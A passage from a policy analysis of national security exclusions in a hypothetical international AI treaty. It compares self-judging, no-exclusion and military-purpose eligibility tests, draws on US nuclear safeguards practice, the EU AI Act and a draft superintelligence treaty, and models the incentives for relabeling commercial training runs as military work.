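# Eligibility tests for national security exclusions in an international AI treaty

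## Why some AI facilities would be closed to inspectors, and how that could be abused

An international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) could cap the size of the models that companies and governments train, or require states to report large training projects and let others monitor them. It would need inspectors, because states that distrust one another would not take each other's word. The inspectors would work mostly in data centers, the buildings that house AI chips. Some data centers also do work for armed forces and intelligence services, and governments would want to keep foreigners out of those. The treaty might therefore contain a national security exclusion, a clause that lets a state lawfully withhold certain facilities from routine inspection. Routine inspection means scheduled visits or continuous monitoring that apply to every covered site without any suspicion of a breach.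 An eligibility test is the rule that decides which facilities may become excluded sites. If the rule is loose, a company or its government can avoid routine inspection by relabeling, which means presenting commercial training as military or secret work.

No treaty with such inspections is in force as of early December 2026. The nearest thing to a binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it had not taken effect by September. It needs five ratifications, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), while the Council of Europe counts 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union. The Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that UN-backed talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November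 with an agreement to continue for two more years. The United States and China have agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but that principle concerns the use of force, not the training of models. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes a domestic arrangement in which six American companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by the end of the year.

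### What inspectors would check

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, identify two violations that a treaty body would have to detect: unauthorized training runs, such as those above an agreed size or without a license, and unauthorized data centers, such as those with more computing capacity than the treaty allows. Inspectors can check whether a data center is too large by counting its chips during a visit. Finding out what the chips have been used for is harder, and Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that keep some form of activity log.

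Training produces a model. Chips process large quantities of text, images or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until its outputs improve. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. The same chips can do both, so a treaty on training cannot simply ban the hardware. It could require the chips to be switched off, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that this might be very damaging, because AI systems could by then be producing a great deal of economic value or supporting critical services. Inspectors would instead have to let permitted computing continue and identify the large training runs.

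The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The total does not depend on how a developer schedules the work. At the same efficiency, 10,000 chips running for 100 days perform as many operations as 100,000 identical chips running for 10 days. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, so a model with one trillion parameters and 52 trillion tokens of data would need about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The measure also suits a treaty because an inspector can estimate an upper limit from the number of chips, their speed and their running time, without seeing the model or the data.

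FLOP is still a rough guide to danger. Nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and better algorithms and data keep making models of a given size more capable, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organization. The paper's draft treaty therefore sets low limits. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. By the paper's figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the draft would forbid training another model on that scale.

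The same draft covers even quite small collections of hardware. Any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at peak. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that seven include on-site inspectors. Six also include challenge inspections, which a state can demand when it suspects a breach. The paper bases its own analysis on the principle that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under a control regime. An excluded site is a deliberate exception to this principle. It may hold enough chips for a forbidden training run, and the treaty body may know where it is, but no inspector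 routinely checks what the chips are used for.

### How much one closed site could train

Consider a commercial site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Chips do not sustain their peak speed in training, because they spend part of the time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that the site achieves 40% of its peak. (Scher and colleagues assume 50% when they estimate the cost of training runs.) Its working speed is then:

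100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the site performs about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, enough for the trillion-parameter model described above.

Two laws now in force show roughly how much training compute legislators have thought warrants special attention to a model. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and its developer takes on extra duties. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The example site would pass both thresholds well within one 90-day period. Neither law caps the size of a training run or lets foreign inspectors in.

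| Threshold | Origin | Time the example site needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Draft superintelligence treaty: approval and monitoring begin | About 4 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | Draft superintelligence treaty: prohibition begins | About 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | About 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | About 29 days |

A site of this size would be very hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with about 10 megawatts of power, and they report that satellite surveillance reliably detects facilities above that level. At that ratio, the example site would draw around 100 megawatts. An owner who wanted to escape inspection would do better to obtain a lawful reason to keep inspectors out than to try to hide the building, so relabeling matters most for large sites like this one.

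### What a state has to protect

A government may have a legitimate reason to keep inspectors out of a data center. Its intelligence service may use the site to search intercepted messages or satellite images, and an inspector who learned what was in the data could work out whom the service watches and which communications it can read. Even file names or the languages in a dataset might reveal some of this.

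Weapons work raises a similar problem. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, simulates nuclear warheads for the US government. Its processors can also train AI models, so a treaty that counted AI chips might well cover a machine like it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists rerunning a sample of a chip's calculations as one way to confirm what the chip has done, but El Capitan's operators could not let a foreign inspector do that or read the programs.

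Computing capacity can be secret too. A rival who knew how many chips an army had, where they were and what powered them would learn something about how much AI-assisted planning or cyber work the army could sustain, and would know what to attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that data centers may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals. This secret would be hard to protect under a treaty, because capacity is the first thing inspectors would want to measure.

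Advocates of inspection concede much of this. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their own plan, and Wasil and colleagues expect on-site inspections to raise objections about privacy and sovereignty. Technology may reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that states could verify compliance with rules on data-center AI within a few years if they made serious efforts. One scheme they describe combines special verification hardware with a jointly checked data center that runs privacy-preserving computations. But someone has to build and install that equipment first, and a defense ministry would have to trust it. Until then, at least, states will probably ask for exclusions.

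### The candidate tests, and what they would close

Negotiators have several rules to choose from, and they could combine them:

- A self-judging exclusion lets a state close whatever facilities it chooses, without having to satisfy anyone else.
- A purpose test admits a facility only if it is exclusively, primarily or specifically for military work.
- A compute allowance sets a ceiling on the total computing capacity that one state may keep in excluded sites.
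- A workload share test requires a minimum percentage of a facility's computing to be military.
- A declaration requirement makes exclusion conditional on a formal report to the treaty body that the site exists, with agreed facts such as its location and capacity.
- A sunset clause ends an exclusion on a set date unless the parties renew it.
- A review clause has the parties re-examine an exclusion or its criteria at set intervals, without ending either automatically.

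The treaty would also have to settle what the state may close, which can matter as much as the eligibility test. An exclusion can cover a whole site, one building, a cluster (a group of chips wired together to work on the same task) or a single workload. Suppose the example site rents 5,000 of its 100,000 chips to a defense ministry. If the exclusion covers the whole site, inspectors also lose access to the 95,000 chips that serve commercial customers. If it covers only the ministry's cluster, they lose access to 5,000 chips, which could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at the same utilization. That is one twentieth of what the whole site could perform, but still more than the EU threshold.

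Narrow exclusions hide less, but verifying them brings inspectors closer to the secrets being protected. To confirm that a closed cluster is separate, inspectors have to check that no high-speed cables connect it to the chips next door. To exclude a workload, they have to establish when the military job starts and ends and which chips it uses, which the state may want to keep secret. The boundary of a whole excluded site is much easier to verify from outside. States with real secrets therefore have a legitimate reason to ask for broad exclusions, and their requests would look much like those of a state that intended to cheat.

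### When relabeling pays

Relabeling can be a plain lie, as when a company trains a commercial model in a building labeled military that does no military work. The label can also be partly true. A site might run a defense workload on some of its chips and commercial training on the rest, or a defense ministry might pay for a general-purpose model that the developer later sells to the public. In the second case, the parties could argue for years about whether the training was commercial, because the military contract is real.

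A simple calculation helps to compare the tests. Let B be what the cheat gains from the uninspected training, c the cost of making the site appear eligible, p the probability that others detect the cheating, and F the penalty if they do. Cheating pays when:

B > c + pF

The left side is the gain and the right side is the expected cost, so cheating is unprofitable once p exceeds (B − c) / F. With invented values of B = 100, c = 20 and F = 200, the detection probability must exceed 80 / 200, or 0.4. If a stricter test raises the cost of faking eligibility to 60, that threshold falls to 40 / 200, or 0.2. In this model, resistance to relabeling is the degree to which a test makes cheating unprofitable by raising c or p.

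The formula assumes that the cheat keeps the gain even after being detected. This is often realistic, since a developer can copy a finished model and its engineers keep what they learned. If detection comes early enough to stop the run and the cheat loses everything, cheating is worthwhile only when (1 − p)B > c + pF. With the first set of numbers, it then stops being worthwhile at a detection probability of about 0.27 instead of 0.4. Catching a relabeled run in its first weeks is therefore valuable.

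Penalties are the weak point. A company that deceives its own government risks prosecution, but when the government is a party to the deception, other states have to impose the penalty, and it may amount to sanctions that they hesitate to use. Suppose that F is only 50. If c is 20, cheating is still worthwhile even when detection is certain, because 20 + 50 is less than 100. If c is 60, a detection probability above 0.8 is enough to deter it. Where penalties are this weak, a treaty depends heavily on making eligibility expensive to fake. Other states may also strongly suspect a site but be unable to show what happened inside it. They then impose no penalty, so the effective value of p is lower than their intelligence agencies would estimate.

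These costs must be higher for a cheat than for an honest applicant. Requiring a security clearance for everyone with access to an excluded site would cost a real weapons laboratory little, because it already has such a rule, but a commercial developer might have to replace foreign engineers and turn away customers. A flat fee, by contrast, would cost both the same. Detailed reports on every workload would raise p considerably, but they would also expose the secrets the exclusion is meant to protect, and a state with real military sites might refuse to join a treaty that required them.

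## Two views that reject eligibility tests: state discretion and no exclusions

An eligibility test limits a state's control over which of its sites are excluded from inspection, because other states can ask whether a site qualifies. Two opposing views reject such tests. Under the first, each government decides for itself which sites to exclude, as the United States does with its nuclear sites. Under the second, no government may exclude any site.

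### The case for state discretion

A government that must prove to outsiders that a site is secret has to disclose part of the secret. To keep inspectors out of a data center that searches intercepted messages, it would have to say what the data center does, and the treaty body could still refuse the exclusion. Some governments would rather stay out of the treaty, and inspectors would then see none of their data centers. Under a self-judging exclusion, inspectors lose access only to the sites that the government chooses to exclude. The government also has a lawful way to keep inspectors out of a site in an emergency, when it might otherwise withdraw from the treaty.

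The United States has had an arrangement like this for its nuclear facilities since 1980, which the State Department explained to the Senate in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002). The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, meaning inspections and checks on nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The United States has no such duty because it is a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, but President Johnson pledged in 1967 to open all American nuclear facilities to safeguards except those that the government excluded for national security reasons. Officials call the agreement that carried out his pledge the Voluntary Offer.

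Under the Voluntary Offer, the American government draws up a list of eligible facilities and the IAEA selects the ones it wants to inspect. The government can keep inspectors out of a facility by leaving it off the list.

The arrangement became more demanding after the 1991 Gulf War, when the world learned how far Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program had advanced. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a Model Additional Protocol, which requires states to declare more of their nuclear work and gives inspectors access to more places. The United States signed its own version in 1998, and Article 1.b lets it withhold activities "with direct national security significance" and the associated locations and information. The State Department's analysis says that the United States has "sole discretion" over whether an activity qualifies. It adds that the country will keep some nuclear material and activities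 undeclared, even at certain civil sites, and that the IAEA knows and accepts this.

Congress then limited how open the executive branch could be. A 2006 act, now part of *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* in the United States Code, forbids the government to declare to the IAEA any current or former Defense Department or Energy Department site that has direct national security significance, or to let the agency inspect one under the protocol. The act also restricts environmental sampling for traces of nuclear material. The president must first report to Congress that the sampling will expose nothing of direct national security significance and that it is necessary to help the IAEA detect secret activity in states without nuclear weapons, a requirement that setting a good example to other countries does not meet.

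### How the Defense Department applies the exclusion

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 2060.03* (2019) sets out a procedure for applying these provisions. It describes the exclusion as a "unilateral right" of any lead agency with national security interests at stake. The six lead agencies include the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the Central Intelligence Agency.

The first step is to decide which sites are the department's own. The definition covers any current or former space, structure or land that the department owns, leases, funds or uses, if it has some association with national security or homeland defense. The open-ended list of examples includes intelligence and weapons research, as well as supply, infrastructure and personnel. A private building can be covered because the department pays for work there.

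The department can also exclude a facility that is not its own if the facility's proximity to a defense site, or its association with one, could give inspectors access to that site. Proximity can be a matter of time as well as distance. The exclusion applies only within the United States, so for American government property abroad, the department has to rely on its agreements with the host country.

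Each branch of the department has 60 days to review a proposed list or declaration against its own security requirements. If essential information about a facility is missing, the branch must exclude the facility until the information arrives, and the instruction sets no deadline for that. Similarly, if American agencies disagree about what inspectors may see on an upcoming visit and the treaty's timetable leaves no time to settle the dispute, the department's representatives apply the exclusion until the agencies resolve it.

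A site that passes this review can still be removed from the list at any time if a branch decides that a change in operations, purchases, threats "or other circumstances" requires an exclusion. The removal can be temporary or indefinite, and even facilities already under IAEA safeguards can be removed.

The IAEA learns little about these exclusions. The department declares none of its own activities under the protocol. It also reviews proposed declarations from other agencies and private companies, and removes those that involve its interests before Congress and the IAEA receive them. Officials summarize the exclusions in internal government reports, but the procedure includes no report to the IAEA on what they removed.

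The department must use managed access "to the maximum extent possible" before it resorts to exclusion. Managed access means inspection under agreed restrictions, such as covered equipment or limited routes. The department's branches must also approve any declaration that has no direct security significance for the department, and other agencies can dispute a decision. But all of these checks operate within the American government, and no foreign state or international official reviews the result.

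Procurement rules extend the system to contractors. DFARS's *National security exclusion*, clause 204.470-2 of the department's supplement to the federal purchasing regulations, applies when a contractor tells a defense program manager that it has to report activities under the protocol. The manager can then either conduct a security assessment of whether and how the IAEA could have access, or send the responsible treaty office a written justification for excluding the location. Because contractors cannot grant themselves exclusions, the rule offers some protection against a company that acts alone, but none when the government also wants the site closed to inspectors.

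### One defense contract at the example site

If an AI treaty copied these rules, the defense ministry that rents 5,000 of the example site's 100,000 chips would be able to exclude those chips, because it leases, funds and uses that cluster. The contract would not need to involve weapons. The American definition includes supply and personnel, so a contract to forecast spare-parts orders or process service records might be enough.

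The rule about neighbors determines whether inspectors can check the other 95,000 chips, which may share a building, a network, a cooling system and technicians with the ministry's cluster. If partitions and an escort would keep inspectors from learning about the cluster, the ministry should choose managed access and leave the other chips open to inspection. If it concludes that inspectors might still learn something, it can close the whole site. The ministry could reach either conclusion honestly, and no outsider would be entitled to see its reasoning.

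| What the ministry closes | Chips | FLOP possible in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Its own cluster | 5,000 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| One building of 20,000 chips that contains the cluster | 20,000 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| The whole site | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

How much the contract shields thus depends on a judgment that the ministry makes alone.

The default for missing information may be worse. An operator can keep the whole site closed without lying, just by being slow to supply a network diagram, and every 30 days of delay allow about 10^26 FLOP of unobserved computing. The timing rules also help a cheat. A company could operate openly for a year, sign a defense contract shortly before a large training run, and have the site removed from the list. The exclusion might outlast the contract, because the American rules also cover former sites.

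The cost of appearing eligible (c in the earlier formula) is close to zero here and could be negative, because the ministry pays the company for the work. Defense contracts are also common among the companies that own the largest data centers. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded its main cloud computing contract to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. If one contract were enough to qualify, the American government could keep inspectors out of much of the computing capacity that other states most want to inspect.

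### Why other states accepted the American exclusion

In his letter in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, Powell defends the arrangement by its results. In the 1960s, states without nuclear weapons worried that safeguards would put their industries at a disadvantage, because inspections cost money and inspectors might pick up trade secrets. By accepting the same inspections at its civil plants, the United States showed that it would bear the same burden. Powell calls this offer critical to getting countries such as Germany and Japan to accept the NPT. The pattern repeated in the 1990s, when many states without nuclear weapons urged the United States to accept the Model Additional Protocol voluntarily, and it agreed on condition that it kept a national security exclusion. By the end of March 2002, 61 states had signed protocols of their own.

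The United States government gave this account while asking its Senate to approve the protocol, and it said that the offer of inspections, rather than the exclusion, persuaded other states. Still, the United States attached the exclusion both times, and other states went ahead. This is evidence that a self-judging exclusion need not wreck a wider inspection system.

The American protocol is weaker evidence about an AI treaty, because the United States had no obligation to accept IAEA safeguards. The letter says that the protocol contains "no arms control or disarmament undertakings". Everybody knew that the United States had nuclear weapons, and the NPT did not forbid it to make them, so other states did not need inspections to find out whether it was doing so. The protocol was meant partly to help the IAEA develop techniques for use in other countries. In an AI treaty, by contrast, the United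 States and China would probably be restricting each other, and a hidden training run at an American or Chinese site would be the breach that inspectors were looking for.

States that were required to accept safeguards got less freedom. INFCIRC/153, the standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, attaches conditions to its military exclusion. Those states also lack the American right to use managed access to protect national security activities.

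The commercial argument for the Voluntary Offer counts against a broad exclusion for AI. Germany and Japan wanted reassurance that American industry would face the same inspections as theirs. If an American AI company could close a commercial data center to inspectors by taking on a defense contract, it would escape inspections that its foreign competitors still faced. The reassurance depends on keeping commercial sites open to inspectors, which is much harder when the same chips serve both commercial and defense customers.

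### What restrains a self-judging exclusion

The one convention that states have negotiated on AI has a broad national security exclusion. Under Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, a party need not apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The activities must still comply with applicable international law, including human rights obligations, and respect the party's democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defense altogether. The convention gives no procedure for claiming the exclusion and does not require a party to report which activities it has excluded. It is not yet in force. Because it provides for no inspections of data centers, governments gave up little by making the exclusion so broad. The text is therefore a guide to what they would ask for in a treaty with inspectors, but it is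 little evidence of what they would accept.

One objection to state discretion is that a government could close every site that matters. Defenders can reply that large sites are hard to hide, so other governments can estimate what share of its capacity a state has closed. If the share is too large, they can close sites of their own or leave the treaty. A state that wants access to its rivals' data centers therefore has a reason to close fewer sites.

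International law may also limit a state's discretion. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel considered Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to other countries. Russia relied on a clause that allows a state to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests during a war or other emergency in international relations. It argued that the panel had no power to review that decision, and the United States took a similar view of the clause. The panel disagreed, holding that it could decide whether an emergency existed and that a state must act in good faith in identifying its security interests and in linking its measures to them. Russia had to explain its interests well enough to show that they were genuine, and the restrictions had to be a plausible way of protecting them. Russia met this standard and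 won. An AI treaty with similar wording might therefore rule out an entirely invented military purpose, provided that it also gave a tribunal jurisdiction, but a site with a real defense contract would probably pass.

Both replies work best against gross abuse. If a state closes 60% of its largest data centers to inspectors, its rivals can see the pattern and respond. Closing only two, each with some genuine military work, looks the same as honest use, yet one large site is enough for a serious breach. Retaliation also damages the treaty, because it closes more sites. A self-judging exclusion might be tolerable in an agreement that aims to build confidence through reporting, but it fits badly with a cap on training, where a single undetected breach defeats the purpose.

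### A treaty that exempts no site

One argument against all exclusions is that even a narrow one can hide a serious violation of a strict limit. For example, the ministry's 5,000 chips would need about six days to exceed 10^24 FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training.

Applying the same limits and monitoring to armies and companies also simplifies inspection. Inspectors only have to find out whether a training run is too large, without having to settle the difficult question of whether it is military or commercial. A company gains nothing by pretending to do military work, because the military has no exemption.

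The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed of its kind. It defines a covered cluster by its computing capacity and how its chips are connected, regardless of who owns them or why. The examples include "every supercomputer", so El Capitan, which is used to simulate warheads, would need monitoring. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each state would have to move all covered clusters into declared facilities. It would also have to submit a register of the chips' location, type, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. A state would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the treaty's technical body would have to approve the move.

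Declared facilities would then undergo continuous on-site verification. The draft's possible methods include human inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, devices on the chips themselves, and reruns of the operator's declared work. If the technical body decides that the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This reverses the American nuclear rule, under which the Defense Department keeps inspectors out of a site when it lacks information about it.

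None of the draft's fifteen articles contains a national security exclusion. The closest provision is paragraph 5 of Article VII, which lets the technical body use different methods at different sites, depending on how sensitive they are and how likely they are to be used for AI. Sensitive facilities might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centers, some of which do work unrelated to AI. They offer the lighter methods as a compromise, but insist that someone still verify that these sites are not doing dangerous AI work. They also admit that unequal treatment could weaken the agreement if other states thought it unfair.

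The draft covers military training below the ban in less detail. For any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a state would have to report all of its training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would have to approve the run in writing. An intelligence service that wanted to train a modest model on intercepted messages would therefore have to show them to its main rival. The state would supervise and log access to the data, and inspectors could not take data or storage devices away, but they could remember what they had read. The draft allows exceptions for activities that its director-general considers safe, such as medical technology, and does not name military work among them.

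### Inspecting a secret site without learning its secrets

If no site can be closed, protecting secrets depends on how inspectors do their work. Nuclear inspections offer some practical methods. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* summarizes an arrangement between the United States and the IAEA that allows the host to remove sensitive papers, cover displays and equipment, log computers off and restrict instruments to the purpose of the visit. In exceptional cases, the host may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. The State Department expected such measures to work at some installations where unclassified civil work takes place alongside national security work, as it does at the example site.

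Some of these methods would work in a data center. Inspectors could count chips while screens were dark, trace the cables between the ministry's cluster and its neighbors, and read a power meter outside a closed room. But nuclear inspectors can usually do their job without examining the computers, which are what data center inspectors need to examine. If the host covers the computers and logs them off, inspectors can count them but can't learn what they do. Managed access can therefore support a limit on cluster size more easily than a limit on training. Under the American rules, the Defense Department also closes a site to inspectors when managed access cannot protect a secret, a fallback that a treaty with no exclusions would lack.

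Digital tools might fill this gap. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to govern even that work in detail. They therefore propose narrow-purpose verification hardware and a shared data center that both sides have checked. The hardware does a specific verification job, so it does not need the broad access of a general monitoring computer. The data center analyzes the sensitive records and can release a conclusion without releasing the records.

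In a simplified version of how this could work, a sealed device on the network cables stores a digital fingerprint of the data that passes through. If the operator later alters its records, they will no longer match the fingerprint. The operator keeps the records encrypted. The two sides pick some at random, and the shared data center decrypts them, reruns the calculations and tells the foreign state only whether each record is accurate and within the treaty's limits. The foreign state never sees the messages, images or programs.

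The number of checks depends on how small a violation the treaty has to catch. If a fraction f of the records is false, and every check of a false record exposes it, the probability that n random checks find at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If the operator misdescribes 10% of the work, inspectors who make 30 checks have about a 96% chance of finding a false record. If a violation uses only 1% of the work, they would need about 300 checks for a 95% chance. On the example site, 1% means 1,000 chips, which could perform about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, three times the draft's limit. Enforcing a strict limit on training therefore requires many more checks, and each check puts more secret material through a machine that a rival helped to build.

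The equipment is also some years away. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop on-chip mechanisms that could withstand a state trying to cheat undetected. They hope retrofitting existing chips would take another one or two years, if states were already tracking those chips. In the meantime, their draft relies on inspectors with continuous physical access or on switching the chips off, both of which a defense ministry would find hard to accept.

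### What the no-exclusion view leaves unsettled

States with real secrets may refuse to sign, and espionage would not be their only objection. The draft's list of monitoring methods includes a remote switch that would let the treaty's Executive Council disable chips when it cannot verify compliance. Military commanders would see the danger of relying on such chips in a war. Other states could also learn from the register alone where an army's AI computing is and how much it has, however well the technology protected the work itself.

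Supporters of no exclusions can answer that the most secret work does not have to run on large AI clusters. Ordinary computers fall outside the monitoring, and so do isolated groups of chips below 16 H100-equivalents, which could still run many existing models on a few sensitive documents at a time. Sensitive work that stays on monitored clusters would be better protected as verification equipment improved. This reply is reasonable for a small analysis office, but it does not help an agency that uses AI to search millions of intercepted messages every day. It is also doubtful that the major powers would sign on these terms.

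The secrecy problem also depends on who receives the inspectors' findings. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body passes everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related version on the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives that work to an international agency, which would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. This would protect military secrets better, but the United States and China would have to trust the agency's judgment instead of checking the evidence themselves.

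The two versions also have different rules for inspecting suspected sites. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which at first means the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own military site and veto the technical body's decisions, including its choice of verification methods. Both would keep some of the discretion that other states would not have. In the website's version, a majority of a 15-member council can approve a challenge inspection, so no state could block one alone.

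Lighter monitoring for sensitive sites brings back the relabeling problem on a smaller scale. Suppose full monitoring has a 0.9 probability of catching a forbidden run and lighter monitoring has a 0.6 probability. With a gain from cheating of 100, a penalty of 100 and a cost of 20 for appearing sensitive, cheating stops being worthwhile once the probability of detection reaches 0.8. Only full monitoring would deter cheating, so a company would have a reason to present its site as military. The draft lists sensitivity and likely AI use as the considerations, but it does not define a sensitive site, specify what evidence a state must give, or set a minimum level of monitoring. The technical body would therefore need an eligibility test for lighter monitoring, even though no site was formally exempt.

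## Tests of military purpose

Under a purpose test, a state may close a facility to inspectors only if the facility's purpose is military. Such a test could be a compromise between a government that wants to protect its secrets and a rival that wants inspections. Supporters argue that it ties the exclusion to the need for secrecy, since warhead simulations, unlike commercial chatbot training, need protection from foreign inspectors. A company that sells only to the public would also know in advance that its data centers will stay open to inspection.

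Negotiators would have to decide what makes a facility military. They could require that it do only military work, that military work be its primary purpose, that it be specially designed for military use, or that its AI development take place under the direct authority of the state.

A strictly military test might let the United States keep inspectors out of an interception data center but require Britain to admit them to an identical one. The US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, belongs to the Defense Department, while its British counterpart, GCHQ, answers to the Foreign Secretary. To protect both, the exclusion would have to cover intelligence work as well.

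### Exclusive purpose

The European Union's AI Act has the strictest wording. In the final text from the Council of the EU, Article 2(3) excludes AI systems to the extent that companies or agencies sell, deploy or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. It exempts systems from product rules and doesn't address data center inspections, so it is a precedent for a treaty's wording more than for its enforcement.

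Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, deals with changes of use. If anyone uses a military system for another purpose, even temporarily, the system comes under the Act, and that user must make sure it complies. A system sold for both military and civilian purposes is under the Act from the start. An army can use a civilian system for defense without bringing that use under the Act.

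According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, for example, a company that offers both police forces and national security agencies a system for recognizing people at a distance must comply with the Act, but the Act does not cover an intelligence agency's own use of the system. A military system converted to civilian use must be checked for compliance before the new use begins.

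Article 3 of the Act defines 68 terms, but not "military purposes". ECNL (2022), a European civil society organization, pointed out the same gap in the draft, which referred readers to EU treaty provisions that do not define the term either. "National security" has a firmer meaning because the EU's Court of Justice has limited it to protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. The Commission's guidelines note that the Court does not count road safety or the administration of justice. An analysis on Verfassungsblog, a legal scholarship site, warns that national security is still hard to distinguish from public security, which the Act does cover.

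If a treaty applied "exclusively" to whole sites, a single commercial customer would disqualify a site from the exclusion, so inspectors would need to find only one. The example site would stay open to inspection whether the defense ministry rented 5% of its chips or 60%. A ministry that wanted secrecy would have to move its work to a site that served nobody else.

This separation costs money. Suppose the ministry needs 5,000 chips at busy times but only 2,000 on an average day. On a shared site, the operator can rent out the other 3,000. In a separate building, they sit idle. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip, that is roughly $94 million of unused hardware, and a second power supply and more guards would add to the expense. A ministry might accept this for its most secret work and leave the rest on shared sites under managed access.

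The test is weaker against a developer that trains only its own models. A cloud provider has customers, and their contracts, payments and network traffic show that its site is partly commercial. A developer needs no customers until training is over. It could put up a new building, obtain security clearances for the staff, train one large model there, describe the whole project as military research, and later sell the model from somewhere else. The word "exclusively" is therefore more useful against a military label that is partly true than against one that is entirely false.

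### Primary purpose

Under a primary-purpose test, a mostly military site could keep a few commercial customers and still qualify for the exclusion, so ministries would not have to separate the two kinds of work. English law applies a similar test to documents that a party wants to withhold in litigation. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), the widow of a man killed in a railway collision sought the railway's internal report on the accident, which it had prepared both to improve safety and to defend itself in court. The House of Lords held that the railway could withhold the report only if litigation was its dominant purpose, found that the two purposes carried equal weight, and ordered the railway to hand it over. The judges had evidence of why the railway wrote the report, but a treaty body might have to determine the main purpose of a site that it could not enter.

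It would also have to choose what to measure. Suppose the ministry reserves 60,000 of the example site's 100,000 chips but uses only half of them on average, while commercial customers use the other 40,000 constantly. The ministry pays twice the commercial price for every chip it reserves because it demands extra security.

| Measure | Ministry's share of the site |
|---|---|
| Chips reserved | 60% |
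| Chip-hours used | 43% |
| Revenue | 75% |

The site is primarily military by two of these measures and primarily commercial by the third, even though nobody has lied. Each side would argue for the measure that suited it.

Revenue is the easiest to manipulate, since a company and a friendly government can agree on any price. The ministry could use only 5,000 chips and still provide most of the site's revenue if it paid just over 19 times the commercial rate. That would be expensive and conspicuous, but a government could spread the money over several contracts or describe part of it as a subsidy for secure construction. Other states would have trouble objecting because defense contracts are often secret.

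Floor space is easier to check from a building plan, but it is a poor measure of computing because the ministry's equipment may stand in half-empty rooms and both customers share the cooling plant. Intent is closer to what people usually mean by purpose, but the evidence for it is mostly documents the owner wrote. If a tribunal can obtain the facts, it can compare a program's stated purpose with what the program did, as the International Court of Justice did with Japanese whaling in 2014.

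Negotiators could define "primary" as a fixed percentage of chip-hours, but that would create a workload share test, and inspectors would need records of the secret work to apply it. If they left "primary" undefined and the example site qualified at 60%, the exclusion would also cover the site's 40,000 commercial chips. Those chips could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, enough to exceed California's threshold.

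### Special design for military use

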